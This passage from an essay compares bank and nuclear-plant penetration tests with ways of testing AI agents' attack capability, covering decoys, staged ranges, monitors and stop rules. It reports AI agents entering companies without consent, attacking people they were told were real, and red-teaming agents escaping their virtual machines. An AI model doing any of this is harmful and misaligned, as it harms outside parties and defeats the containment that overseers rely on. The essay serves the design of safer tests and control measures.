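These restrictions exclude some of what real criminals do. A gang that can bribe a bank clerk may not need to break in, so a bank that withstands the test could still be easy to rob. Testers may also avoid fragile old systems for fear of breaking them, although those systems could be the weakest. Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as access that a real attacker would have had to gain alone. This saves time, but a successful test may then not show a complete route from outside. AISI's Zero Energy range had the same limitation.

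Members of the firm's control team also have some interest in a mild result, because they work for the company being tested, though the authority's involvement limits their ability to bring one about. Individual results are rightly confidential because they describe how to attack a bank. The public therefore has no failure record like the NRC's and can't tell whether banks are getting better at resisting attacks.

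### What AI testers can borrow

The leg-up lets testers examine the later parts of an attack even when an earlier part fails. An AI developer can likewise test the parts of a catastrophe separately. It can test whether its agent attempts an attack in a simulation, whether the agent can complete one in a closed range, and whether staff notice a harmless imitation on its real servers. It then has to argue that these results can be combined, for instance that real attempts are no harder to spot than the imitations.

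Harmless targets are easier to set up in computing than at a power plant. A developer can plant decoy files and fake passwords on its own servers and record whether an agent takes them. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* (2026) summarises a proposal to test agents in stages, first on simulated networks and then on authorised targets with decoy data. The proposal would allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases, and would limit it to a list of permitted destinations.

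Authorisation matters as much as harmlessness. The nuclear plant and the bank both know that testers may attack them, even if most of the bank's staff do not. Nobody at the companies that Claude entered had agreed to a test. A list of permitted targets protects outsiders only if the targets' owners have consented and the software blocks connections to anything else.

AI testers have already started using referees. Anthropic's new classifier checks whether an agent is aggressively probing its environment or unexpectedly getting online. If so, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, so it combines a referee with a stop rule. Agreeing on the stop rule beforehand is important because testers watching an interesting attack have a reason to let it run longer.

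The company that wants to put a new model on its servers could therefore run something like a bank's test. It would use the real agent, permissions and monitoring software, with decoys in place of its most valuable files, and it wouldn't tell the night staff. A small control team would watch and could cut the agent off at any moment. This would test how people respond to an alarm, which a mock-up can't reproduce.

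### Where the comparison fails

A mock attacker at a nuclear plant will stop when a referee blows a whistle. People hired to test a bank's security by attacking it are under contract, have reputations to protect and fear prison, so their employers can tell them what is off limits and reasonably expect them to obey. By contrast, in AISI's replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not change the attack rate.

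Rules for an AI agent therefore need software that enforces them whether or not the agent cooperates. When a bank tests its defences, the rules that contain the testers are not in doubt, but the barriers that contain an AI agent may be the weakest part of the test setup. In July, OpenAI's controls for keeping its agents off the internet failed before anyone learned how well Hugging Face's controls would work.

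A second barrier adds little if it shares a flaw with the first, as with layers of misuse safeguards. Human testers almost never look for such a flaw in the barriers that contain them, but OpenAI's red-teaming agents found ways out of the virtual machines that separated them from the host computers.

The referee also has to be fast enough to stop harm before it happens. A person following a mock commando can see what he is about to do, but someone watching hundreds of agents, each taking thousands of actions, will mostly read about those actions afterwards. An automatic monitor therefore has to do the stopping. Any harmful actions it misses add to the risk of the test, which testers have to estimate before they start.

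The three-year intervals don't carry over to AI either. A nuclear plant's walls and pumps stay much the same for years, so a result from two years ago is still useful. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, less than the 12 weeks that the active part of a bank's test takes. A developer following the European timetable would still be testing one model when its successor arrived.

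Some parts of a deployment plan change slowly. For example, a company could run a yearly test of how its night staff respond to an alarm, and repeat it after a reorganisation. But the company needs to retest barriers with every new model, even if the barriers haven't changed, because a stronger model may find a way through that the last one missed, as happened on Zero Energy.
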